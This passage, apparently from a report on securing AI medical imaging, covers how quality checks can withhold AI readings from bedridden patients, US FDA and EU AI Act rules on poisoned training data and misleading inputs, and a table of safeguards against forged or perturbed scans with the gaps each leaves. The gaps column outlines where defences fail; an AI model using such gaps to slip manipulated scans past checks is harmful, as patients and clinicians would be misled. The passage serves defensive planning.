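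A hospital that blocked every image that failed the quality check would withhold AI readings most often from patients who are too ill to get up. The check passed 83% of X-rays taken with the beam entering from the back, the usual arrangement for patients who can stand, but only 48% of those taken from the front, often with portable machines at the bedside. Sending the failed images to a radiologist without an AI reading would do less harm than rejecting them.

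### What regulators require

Since March 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set security requirements for manufacturers seeking authorisation for a medical device that contains software and can connect to the internet. They must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses and a list of the device's software components. They must also have procedures that give reasonable assurance of security, and provide updates. Devices that the FDA authorised earlier can stay in use without meeting these requirements.

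FDA guidance adds nonbinding recommendations on checking data integrity. In January 2025, the agency published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that lists corrupted training data and inputs designed to mislead a model among the risks manufacturers should address. The law is aimed at manufacturers, so a hospital may own equipment that can sign or encrypt scans but leave the feature switched off.

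The EU AI Act is more specific about attacks on AI. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, with measures, where appropriate, against corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, but it does not require evidence that awareness reduces the bias.

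These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law to August 2, 2028. These products include medical devices that need outside assessment, as most diagnostic imaging software does. Until August 2028, the main protection comes from the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which already requires manufacturers to consider information security and specify safeguards against unauthorised access.

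### What each safeguard covers

| Safeguard | Manipulation it addresses | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Signature made by the scanner | Edits and perturbations added to the file after signing | Scans that were false when signed, unsigned archives, changes made after the check |
| Signature on the AI's results | AI readings altered on the way back to the clinician | Wrong readings that the AI itself produced |
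| Encrypted transfer | Changes made while the scan crosses the network | Changes made on a server, workstation or AI system |
| Watermark in genuine scans | Edited scans, often including the location of the edit | Unmarked scans, added noise, damage from ordinary compression |
| Watermark added by image generators | Synthetic and edited scans from those products | Tools that add no watermark, and marks that a forger removes |
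| Forgery detector | Edited and synthetic scans, including those from outside the hospital | Unfamiliar generators and scanners, compressed files, many false alarms |
| Verified record of the examination | Synthetic scans presented as real | False or missing records |
| Adversarial training | Perturbations of the kinds used in training | Realistic edits, new kinds of attack, possible loss of ordinary accuracy |
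| Checks on images before AI analysis | Some perturbed or synthetic images | Attacks designed to pass the check, and genuine scans wrongly stopped |
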